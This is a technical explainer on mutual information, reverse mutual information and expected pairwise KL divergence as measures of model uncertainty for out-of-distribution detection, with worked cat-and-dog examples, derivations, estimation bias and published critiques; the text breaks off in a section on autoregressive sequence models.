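# Mutual Information, Reverse Mutual Information and Expected Pairwise KL as Measures of Model Uncertainty on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

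## Background: sampled models, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Mutual information, reverse mutual information and expected pairwise KL divergence measure model uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in a classifier's prediction that arises because several different models fit the training data about equally well. Each is computed by running a handful of such models on the same input and measuring how far their predictions are from one another or from their average. A large value means that the prediction for that input depends heavily on which model is used. Engineers use these measures mainly to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data or to refer doubtful cases to a person.

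Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a pigeon. The classifier must divide all its probability between "cat" and "dog". The pigeon photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it is unlike the training data. A photograph of a rare dog breed is unusual but still in-distribution.

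A single network can be very confident about the pigeon. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities, and a raw score that keeps growing as inputs move away from the training data becomes a probability close to 1. In the paper's illustration, a point far from all the data is assigned to one class with probability 1. Suppose one network puts 95% on "cat" for the pigeon, while four others, just as good at telling cats from dogs, put 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% on "cat". This disagreement suggests that the first network's confidence is an accident of training.

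The five models could also have agreed on a wrong answer, since they learned from the same photographs. A measure of disagreement would then be low for an input that should be flagged. The approach relies on plausible models disagreeing about inputs unlike their training data.

### Where the sampled models come from

For a given input, a model with weights w assigns each possible class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Bayesian statistics treats the right weights as unknown. It starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that if L(w) is the regularised loss used in ordinary training, the posterior probability of w is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so it falls exponentially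 as the loss rises.

Draw one model from the posterior and write p_w for its class probabilities on the input. This is a posterior sample. The average prediction, p̄, is the mean of p_w over the posterior; other names for it are the posterior predictive distribution and the Bayesian model average. With N samples the estimate is

p̄(y) ≈ [p_w1(y) + p_w2(y) + … + p_wN(y)] / N

For the pigeon, the five probabilities of "cat" average to exactly 0.5.

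Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, because it requires summing exp(−L(w)) over every possible setting of perhaps millions of weights. Researchers therefore approximate it, and three methods are common.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train the same architecture several times on the same data (five times by default), with a new random initialisation and data shuffle each time, and average the resulting probabilities. They offered deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, so treating the members as draws from a posterior is a loose reading. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) treat them this way in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, using ensembles of ten.

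Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Gal and Ghahramani also leave it on at prediction time and pass the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and so gives different class probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani show that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference in a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process.

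The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values, and draws new weights from it. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss rises steeply. Daxberger and colleagues point out that a user can apply the method after training, even to a downloaded network. By default, their software varies only the last layer's weights.

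Ensemble members come from separate training runs, while Laplace samples all lie around a single solution. The choice of method can change which measure performs best.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

To measure disagreement one needs a way to compare two sets of class probabilities. The measures here all take theirs from log loss, under which a forecast that gave probability q(y) to the outcome that occurred pays −log q(y). A confident forecast that turns out wrong pays heavily. Three averages of this loss matter, each a sum over the classes y:

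H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

CE(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The entropy H(p) is the expected loss when outcomes follow p and the forecast is p itself. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally, which for two classes and natural logarithms gives log 2, about 0.693. The cross-entropy CE(p, q) is the expected loss when outcomes follow p but the forecast is q. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the difference, the extra loss from forecasting q instead of p, and so

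CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p || q)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Let p be (0.5, 0.5) and q be (0.9, 0.1). If outcomes follow p and the forecast is q, the cross-entropy is 1.204, the sum of an entropy of 0.693 and a divergence of 0.511. If outcomes follow q and the forecast is p, the cross-entropy is 0.693, the sum of an entropy of 0.325 and a divergence of 0.368.

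The gap widens as q becomes more extreme. When q is (0.99, 0.01), KL(p || q) is 1.614 and KL(q || p) is 0.637. When q is (1, 0), KL(p || q) is infinite because q gives zero probability to an outcome that happens half the time, while KL(q || p) is 0.693. Mutual information and reverse mutual information compare the same sampled models with the same average and differ only in the direction of the KL divergence.

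### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

The identity suggests a way to divide uncertainty. Let p now be the true class probabilities of an input and q a model's prediction. The model's expected log loss is then the sum of H(p), which no model can avoid, and KL(p || q), which is zero only when the prediction equals the truth. Kotelevskii and Panov build on this split, and so does *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). H(p) is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. KL(p || q) is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model and which more data could in principle reduce. Their sum is total uncertainty.

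*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely cited survey, gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while being quite unsure of that figure for lack of data. The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric in the first case and has a large epistemic part in the second. Similarly, all five networks in the cat-and-dog classifier might give "cat" 50% on a very dark photograph in which the animal could be either. The average prediction and its entropy, 0.693, are then the same as for the pigeon, and only the spread of the individual predictions distinguishes the two inputs.

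In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so we cannot compute KL(p || q) directly. Every usable measure replaces them with something built from the sampled models, and different replacements give different measures.

Kotelevskii and Panov write that the two kinds of uncertainty have "no common strict formal definition", and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a small example to show how widely definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. A learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one under which the outcome is certain to be "yes" and one under which it is certain to be "no". If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of models still in play, there is almost none, because only two remain. A third school measures it by how far an input lies from the training data, which the example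 does not specify.

Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error however much data one collects. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers count this error as aleatoric, since the chosen class of models cannot remove it, while others do not, since a better class could. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that even plain noise can shrink if one measures more about each case.

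Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both what mutual information measures and what more training data would remove. The proof uses two types of input. All the training data are of the first type, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label of every input of the second type equals the same hidden bit, about which the training data carry no information. The uncertainty about this label comes entirely from missing knowledge, and the mutual information is the full log 2. More training data of the first type never lowers it, but a single labelled example of the second type removes it completely. Young accepts the reply that "reducible" can mean reducible by some data or other, but then whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. The construction is artificial, but it closely resembles the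 OOD setting, where the inputs of interest lie by definition outside the range of the training data.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute much of the confusion about these two terms to researchers using each for several distinct quantities. For instance, the mean entropy of the sampled models is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but it only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the estimate can be highly inaccurate. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive many of the rival measures from one decomposition by changing the loss function, and conclude that differences between measures reflect modelling choices and are not contradictions. One can compute and compare all of these measures without settling the dispute, but it is harder to say what a good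 result proves about epistemic uncertainty.

### Testing a measure by the order it produces

The correct epistemic uncertainty of an input is unknown, so researchers judge measures by their usefulness on some task, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. OOD detection is among the most common of these tasks. The standard set-up owes much to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Researchers train on one dataset, mix its test images with images from another, give every image an uncertainty score, and check whether the images from the second dataset score higher. The 2016 baseline used only one network and scored each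 input by its largest class probability, with a low value marking a suspect input.

Researchers often train models on CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and use SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Kotelevskii and Panov call SVHN "hard" OOD because house numbers belong to none of the ten classes. They call blurred copies of CIFAR10 images "soft" OOD because these look different from the training images but still belong to the original classes.

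The usual summary of such a test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation. The table shows invented scores from three measures for the cat-and-dog classifier on four photographs.

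| Photograph | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon (OOD) | 0.90 | 12.0 | 0.30 |
| Truck (OOD) | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Dark photo of a cat (in-distribution) | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Clear photo of a dog (in-distribution) | 0.10 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

Pairing each OOD photograph with each in-distribution one gives four pairs. Under measure A, the pigeon scores above both the cat and the dog, but the truck scores above only the dog, so three of the four pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 75%. Measure B gives quite different scores but ranks the photographs in the same order, so its AUROC is also 75%. Measure C ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 100%, although its scores are small.

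AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten, or taking logarithms of positive scores, does not change it. Selective prediction, in which the classifier declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs, also uses the scores only to sort the inputs. We can therefore compare measures with very different scales. However, a high AUROC does not show where to set the threshold for an alarm.

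When only the order of the inputs matters, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, can be used to measure how similar two orders are. It is the number of pairs of inputs that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. The four photographs make six pairs. Measures A and B agree on all six, so tau is 1. Measures A and C agree on four and disagree on two, because C, unlike A, ranks the truck above the pigeon and the cat, so tau is 2/6, or about 0.33. Schweighofer and colleagues use a variant called tau-b, which corrects for ties.

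Two measures with a tau of 1 must have the same AUROC on those inputs, but two measures with the same AUROC can still rank the inputs differently. If the pigeon and the truck swap places under measure C, tau between the old order and the new one drops to 0.67, while the AUROC stays at 100% because both photographs are OOD and the test never compares them with each other. Measures with different names can also rank inputs similarly. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. When the orders are that close, an estimate meant for one kind of uncertainty can do nearly as well on a test meant for the other.

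## Mutual information: divergence from each model to the average

Mutual information (MI) is the mean KL divergence from the sampled models' predictions to their average:

MI = mean over w of KL(p_w || p̄)

For the pigeon, the five models' predictions (95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% on "cat") diverge from their average by 0.495, 0.368, 0, 0.368 and 0.495, so MI, the mean of these divergences, is 0.345. The models agree on the very dark photograph, so every divergence is zero and MI is too.

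### Three forms of one quantity

Two other formulas always give the same number. One comes from writing the KL divergence as a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(p_w || p̄) = −Σ p_w(y) log p̄(y) − H(p_w)

Now average over the models. The factor log p̄(y) is the same for every model, so averaging only turns p_w(y) into p̄(y), and the sum becomes the entropy of the average prediction. Hence

MI = H(p̄) − mean over w of H(p_w)

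which is the entropy of the average minus the expected entropy. For the pigeon this is 0.693 − 0.348 = 0.345. Rearranged, the formula splits total uncertainty, as the entropy of the average measures it, into expected entropy (the aleatoric part) and MI (the epistemic part).

The other formula explains the name. MI is the amount we would learn, on average, about which model is right if we saw the input's label. Before any label arrives, the five models are equally likely, and the entropy of that belief is log 5, or 1.609. Suppose someone labels the photograph "cat". Bayes' rule reweights each model by the probability it gave to "cat", so the models' probabilities become 0.38, 0.36, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.02, with an entropy of 1.264. The label "dog" gives the same five numbers in reverse order. Either way the entropy falls by 0.345. In symbols, with Y for the label and W for the weights,

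MI = I(Y; W) = H(W) − expected H(W | Y)

If all the models give the same probabilities, the label cannot favour one over another, and MI is zero.

For two equally weighted models, MI is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. For more models or unequal weights, it is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### From choosing data to measuring ignorance

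MI came into this field from active learning, where a learner chooses which inputs people should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to pick the input whose label would most reduce the entropy of the model's parameters. Computing that entropy directly is hard when there are many parameters, and their Gaussian process classifiers have infinitely many. It also requires updating the posterior separately for each possible label of each candidate input. Because MI is symmetric, they could compute label entropies instead, using only the current posterior.

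The rewritten formula favours inputs on which the individual models are confident but their average prediction is uncertain, which happens when the models disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. They contrasted it with an older rule that used only the entropy of the average prediction. In classification, that rule can keep selecting inputs near the decision boundary, or inputs whose labels are mostly noise, and the learner gains little from labelling them.

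Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, arrived at the same quantity while working on a different problem, how to separate noise from ignorance in the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over their weights. They reasoned that if the weights are fixed, any remaining entropy must come from noise. Averaging this entropy over the weights gives the aleatoric part, and subtracting that from the total entropy leaves MI. In one test they fitted a network to 750 points scattered unevenly around a noisy curve. MI was highest where the points were sparse, but the total entropy did not distinguish those regions.

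Smith and Gal (2018) applied MI to image classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They argued that a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should have high entropy but low MI, because plausible models would all split their probability between the two digits. They also argued that an image far from the training data should have high MI, because the data barely constrain the prediction there.

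Houlsby and colleagues used MI to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but later researchers used it to describe uncertainty about the label. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) called the split "a principled approach", and *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) listed its three terms as the default measures. Hofman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these measures were still the most common choice in classification, despite criticism.

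### Upper limits

MI is always finite, although a KL divergence can be infinite, because the forecast p̄ is an average that includes p_w. With N equally weighted samples, p̄(y) is at least p_w(y)/N, so the ratio of p_w(y) to p̄(y) is at most N and each divergence is at most log N.

The entropy form gives another limit, because MI cannot exceed H(p̄), which is at most log K for K classes. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits to show that MI is at most the logarithm of N or K, whichever is smaller. With five models and ten classes, the maximum is log 5, or 1.609, although ten classes alone would allow 2.303. MI reaches this maximum only when each model is certain of a different class.

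The limit H(p̄) matters more in practice. Smith and Gal point out that MI must be low when the average prediction is confident, even on an unfamiliar input.

### Estimating MI from a few samples

With N sampled models, the usual estimate is

MI_N = H(p̄_N) − [H(p_w1) + H(p_w2) + … + H(p_wN)] / N

where p̄_N is the mean of those N predictions. The estimate is too low on average. The expected entropy has no systematic error, but entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of a sample mean tends to fall below the entropy of the full posterior's mean. Christensen and colleagues give the exact shortfall for independent samples: it is the expected value of KL(p̄_N || p̄).

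Estimating MI from only a few posterior samples can give a value that is much too low. Suppose half the posterior assigns probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assigns probability 1 to "dog", so that the true MI is 0.693. Two samples agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.693, so the estimate averages 0.347. It averages 0.577 with five samples and 0.640 with ten.

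In practice, ensembles often have only five to ten members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compared MI estimates from ten models with the average estimate over all subsets of five. For a deep ensemble trained on all of CIFAR10, MI was 0.071 with ten members and 0.059 with five. For a Laplace approximation trained on 1% of MNIST, it was 0.766 with ten samples and 0.583 with five.

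The shortfall differs between inputs and is zero where all models agree, so no constant factor can correct it as N/(N − 1) corrects a sample variance. A small sample can therefore change the order of the inputs as well as the size of their scores. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each model left out in turn:

corrected MI = N × MI_N − (N − 1) × (mean of the leave-one-out estimates)

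This cancels the part of the error that shrinks as 1/N and requires no extra runs of the models. On CIFAR10 and MNIST, the corrected averages barely changed with N, except when there were fewer samples than classes. A single estimate can still exceed the largest possible MI. In the cat-or-dog example with two samples, the corrected estimate is exactly right on average, but it is 0 when the samples agree and 1.386, twice the maximum for two classes, when they disagree.

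With few samples, MI is also constrained by expected entropy when the models are very confident. If four models put 100% on "cat" and a fifth puts 99%, the expected entropy is 0.011 and MI is only 0.003, even though the only uncertainty comes from one model differing from the rest. Christensen and colleagues show that with a finite sample, some combinations of low expected entropy and high MI are impossible, and that MI must be smaller than expected entropy when the models almost completely agree. They suggest that this partly explains why MI tends to shrink as networks get larger and more confident. In their experiments, MI fell to about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest networks, while adding ensemble members raised its share.

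### The critique by Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but doubt that its terms measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. They represent a learner's state as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this is a distribution over the chance of "cat", and the sampled models are draws from it. They then list properties that uncertainty measures should have, five of which concern epistemic uncertainty.

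| Property | What it requires | Does MI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | The measure is never below zero | Yes |
| Zero at certainty | It is zero when the belief is concentrated on one set of class probabilities | Yes |
| Maximum at ignorance | It is largest when the belief is uniform over all class probabilities | No |
| Growth with spread | It does not fall when the belief spreads out around the same mean | Yes, but disputed |
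| Indifference to location | It stays the same when the belief moves without changing shape | No |

A sixth property concerns aleatoric and total uncertainty, which should not fall when the belief moves towards an even split between the classes.

MI can rise when a learner rules out possibilities. Suppose the chance of "cat" could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely, a belief often used to represent knowing nothing. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693, and the expected entropy is 0.5, so MI is only 0.193. Most of this learner's uncertainty is therefore counted as chance. Now suppose the learner knows that the chance is either 0 or 100% and considers the two equally likely. MI rises to its maximum of 0.693, although the learner has ruled out everything in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses better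 than it measures ignorance.

**Indifference to location.** Their example compares a uniform belief between 30% and 70% with one between 45% and 85%. Both ranges are 40 points wide, so in their view the epistemic uncertainty should be equal. They report MI values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second is an error. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats), so MI does violate the property, but only slightly. The violation is much larger near certainty. If two models give "cat" probabilities of 45% and 55%, MI is 0.005 nats. If they give 89% and 99%, it is 0.026 nats, about five times as much for the same ten-point gap.

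**Growth with spread.** Wimmer and colleagues say that MI violates this property too, but their counterexample is not valid. It moves from a belief split equally between 45% and 95% to the uniform belief from 0 to 100%, which shifts the mean from 70% to 50%. The property applies only when the mean stays fixed, and MI rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193.

Their objection to expected entropy, which does not depend on any of these properties, is that it averages over the learner's belief, and that belief may be wrong. Under the uniform belief, expected entropy is 0.5, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 if the true chance of "cat" is 50% and zero if it is 100%. Expected entropy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty it is meant to estimate.

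Expected entropy, which the formula counts as irreducible noise, can depend heavily on the amount of training data. Wimmer and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR10 training images. Expected entropy on the test images fell from 0.710 to 0.048 as the training set grew, even though the randomness in the test labels stayed the same.

They also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is a fair coin flip. MI avoids this contradiction only because it is not at its maximum under a uniform belief.

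### How far the defence answers the critique

Hofman and colleagues prove that MI never falls when a belief spreads out around the same mean. MI is the entropy of the average prediction minus the expected entropy of the individual models' predictions. Spreading the belief around a fixed mean leaves the first term unchanged and, because entropy is concave, never raises the second. If every model puts 50% on "cat", MI is 0. If half the models move to 40% and half to 60%, MI is 0.020, and at 10% and 90% it is 0.368. The proof covers a family of measures built from scoring rules, with MI as the log-loss case.

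This settles the dispute by showing that MI does grow with spread, although later papers have repeated the original claim that it does not. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) both list this among MI's failures.

The result also weakens the complaint about ignorance. Suppose we start from the uniform belief and replace each possible chance x of "cat" with a gamble that gives 100% with probability x and 0% otherwise. Each gamble has mean x, so this spreads the belief without changing its mean. It produces a belief split equally between 0% and 100%. Wimmer and colleagues' list of properties includes a strict version of growth with spread, in which the measure must rise, and a weak version, in which it must not fall. Under the strict version, the measure must be higher for the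 split belief than for the uniform one, so it cannot also be largest at ignorance. A measure that satisfies the weak version and is largest at ignorance must have the same value for both beliefs.

Variance, the main alternative, has the same limitation. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts a variance-based measure on the grounds that it avoids the violations reported for MI. But the variance of the chance of "cat" is 0.083 under the uniform belief and 0.25 under the split one, so variance is not largest at ignorance either. Wimmer and colleagues are right that MI does not measure ignorance in their sense, but neither does any measure of epistemic uncertainty that grows strictly with spread.

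The defence does not address location. Variance does not depend on location and is 0.013 for both 40-point ranges. Whether MI should also be independent of location depends on what one wants to measure. Raising the probability of "cat" from 45% to 55% lowers the probability of "dog" from 55% to 45%. Raising "cat" from 89% to 99% lowers "dog" from 11% to 1%, which matters a great deal under log loss.

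Toure and Stephens see a disadvantage in variance here. The variance of a class's probability cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so it is always small for a rare class, however strongly the models disagree about it. When disagreement is moderate, MI is approximately

MI ≈ ½ Σ Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y)

and the division by p̄(y) compensates for that limit. On 7,948 test images in a study of diabetic eye disease, this approximation had a rank correlation of 0.998 with exact MI. The division is also the reason that MI changes with location. For someone screening for a rare disease it may be an advantage.

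Alamri and colleagues reject the method of judging measures by lists of properties. They start from the log loss that would result if outcomes followed a sampled model and the forecast were the true probabilities p. Averaged over the models, this loss is

mean of CE(p_w, p) = KL(p̄ || p) + MI + mean of H(p_w)

On this view, a user who dislikes MI's behaviour near certainty should choose another loss. The view explains why MI is sensitive to location, but it doesn't show that log loss is right for a given task. The equation also contains KL(p̄ || p), the unknown distance from the average prediction to the truth, which MI leaves out.

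A measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grows. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under standard regularity assumptions, MI shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. However, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) cautions that MI is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the model are well specified. This is hard to guarantee for an OOD input, since the cat-and-dog classifier, for example, cannot represent a pigeon.

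## Reverse mutual information and expected pairwise KL

Reverse mutual information (RMI) swaps the two arguments of the divergence in MI. It is the mean KL divergence from the average prediction to the sampled models:

RMI = mean over w of KL(p̄ || p_w)

Expected pairwise KL (EPKL) leaves the average out and compares the models with one another:

EPKL = mean over w and v of KL(p_w || p_v)

Here w and v are independent draws from the posterior. Five models give 25 ordered pairs, five of which pair a model with itself and have zero divergence.

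For the pigeon, the average prediction is an even split. It diverges from the five models by 0.830, 0.511, 0, 0.511 and 0.830, so RMI is 0.536, compared with an MI of 0.345. The pairwise divergences vary widely. If outcomes follow the model that puts 95% on "cat", forecasting 90% adds 0.017 to the expected log loss, while forecasting 5% adds 2.650. Expected pairwise KL, the mean over all 25 pairs, is 0.882. On the very dark photograph, where the models agree, all three measures are zero.

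### Why EPKL is the sum of MI and RMI

Apart from rounding in the last digit, 0.882 is 0.345 plus 0.536. To see why this always holds, write each pairwise divergence as a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

EPKL = mean over w, v of [CE(p_w, p_v) − H(p_w)]

= mean over w, v of CE(p_w, p_v) − mean over w of H(p_w)

Now hold v fixed and average the cross-entropy over w. Since CE(p_w, p_v) = −Σ p_w(y) log p_v(y), each p_w(y) is simply multiplied by a number that does not depend on w. The cross-entropy is therefore linear in its first argument, and averaging over w replaces p_w with p̄:

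mean over w, v of CE(p_w, p_v) = mean over v of CE(p̄, p_v)

This is the only step that uses linearity. It also needs w and v to be independent, because otherwise the mean of p_w for a given v need not be p̄. Splitting the new cross-entropy in the same way as before gives

CE(p̄, p_v) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄ || p_v)

and substituting this into the second line gives

EPKL = [H(p̄) − mean over w of H(p_w)] + mean over v of KL(p̄ || p_v) = MI + RMI

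EPKL is the sum of MI and RMI, and neither can be negative, so EPKL is at least as large as either. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) also proves this identity, and derives the bound on MI directly from Jensen's inequality.

Adding the expected entropy to both sides gives a second way to split total uncertainty:

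expected pairwise cross-entropy = expected entropy + EPKL = H(p̄) + RMI

For the pigeon this total is 1.230, while the entropy of the average is 0.693. Schweighofer and colleagues used this split to correct an earlier claim that only MI fits cleanly into a sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts. Both splits have the same aleatoric part, and the choice between their epistemic parts depends on what one assumes about the true model. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) also uses the EPKL split but calls EPKL "total mutual information", which is easy to confuse with MI.

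Rearranging the identity shows how MI relates to EPKL:

MI = ½ EPKL + ½ (MI − RMI)

The second term is tiny when the models nearly agree, because KL divergence is almost symmetric for similar distributions. MI and RMI are then both close to ½ Σ Var[p_w(y)] / p̄(y), and EPKL is close to twice that. On such inputs, the choice among the three measures mainly affects the scale of the scores.

### Why RMI and EPKL have no upper limit

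The measures separate when the models are confident and disagree. Suppose two equally weighted models give "cat" the probabilities below.

| Probabilities of "cat" | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.637 | 1.614 | 2.252 |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.685 | 2.761 | 3.446 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

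MI levels off at log 2. RMI keeps growing because it contains the term −p̄(y) log p_w(y), which grows without bound as a model's probability for a class that other models consider possible approaches zero. If one sampled model gives zero probability to a class to which another gives nonzero probability, RMI is infinite. EPKL is then infinite too, since it is RMI plus a finite number. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) point out that only measures that use the models' average prediction in place of the true model are guaranteed to be finite.

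A near-zero probability from a single model can sharply raise RMI. If four models put 50% on "dog" and a fifth puts one in a thousand on it, MI is 0.117 and RMI is 0.434. If the fifth model instead puts one in a million on "dog", MI rises only to 0.118 but RMI rises to 0.987, even though the other four models are unchanged and the fifth was already almost certain of "cat". It is an empirical question whether this thousandfold drop carries information about the input or is an accident of how the network scales its raw scores, and near-zero probabilities can reverse which of two inputs ranks as more uncertain.

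In exact arithmetic a softmax never outputs zero, so a finite ensemble of ordinary classifiers always has finite RMI and EPKL. In single precision, however, a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ rounds to zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. Implementations commonly replace very small probabilities with a fixed floor, but then the floor determines the score. For two models that are certain of opposite classes, a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives an RMI of 6.2 and a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10.8. Computing the log probabilities directly from the logits is safer because it avoids the rounding.

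### Estimating RMI and EPKL from a few models

With N sampled models, the RMI estimate is

RMI_N = Σ p̄_N(y) × [log p̄_N(y) − mean over i of log p_wi(y)]

where p̄_N is again the mean of the N predictions. It needs one extra quantity beyond those used for MI, the mean log probability of each class.

EPKL looks more expensive. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, give its cost as proportional to the square of the number of models, and offer their own measure as a cheaper alternative. But linearity removes the pairs from the calculation, as it did in the proof:

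EPKL_N = −Σ p̄_N(y) × [mean over i of log p_wi(y)] − mean over i of H(p_wi)

This takes one pass over the models and classes, as MI does. Computing each pair separately takes time quadratic in the number of models, but this is unnecessary when the divergence is KL.

This formula averages over all N² ordered pairs, including each model's pairing with itself, so EPKL_N is exactly MI_N plus RMI_N. Gillis and colleagues leave out the self-pairings and divide by N(N − 1). The omitted divergences are all zero, so the two versions differ only by a constant factor:

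EPKL over distinct pairs = N/(N − 1) × EPKL_N

The factor is 1.25 for five models and 1.11 for ten. It raises the pigeon's EPKL from 0.882 to 1.102, which is no longer the sum of its MI and RMI. If every input is run through the same number of models, the factor does not change their order, so AUROC stays the same, but an alarm threshold chosen with one version will be wrong for the other.

Multiplying EPKL by 1.25 can change how inputs rank by total uncertainty, the sum of EPKL and expected entropy, because it gives disagreement more weight. An input with much disagreement can then rank above one with much noise. Papers that report the expected pairwise cross-entropy should therefore state which pairs they average over.

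Dividing by N(N − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of EPKL when the true value is finite, because different ensemble members are independent draws. Dividing by N² instead gives an estimate that is, on average, (N − 1)/N times the true value for every input. MI estimates are also too low on average, but they have no such simple correction because the shortfall varies between inputs. In this respect, EPKL is easier to estimate from a small ensemble, although a few very small probabilities can still make the estimate erratic.

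When models nearly agree, all three estimates are too low by roughly the same factor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* uses this approximation to make ensembles of different sizes comparable, multiplying each measure of disagreement by N/(N − 1), which doubles it for a pair of models. According to the paper, the correction is only approximate because its ensemble members are not generally independent draws.

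### Models that write sequences

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, ICLR 2021) introduced RMI for models whose output is a sequence. An autoregressive model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the input and the tokens already generated. Machine translation and speech recognition systems often work this way, as do most large language models.

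If each complete output counts as a class, there are far too many classes to sum over. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹² possible outputs of 20 tokens. Nobody can list their probabilities, but the probability of any single output is easy to compute, because the chain rule of probability makes it a product:

p_w(y) = p_w(y₁) × p_w(y₂ | y₁) × … × p_w(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1))

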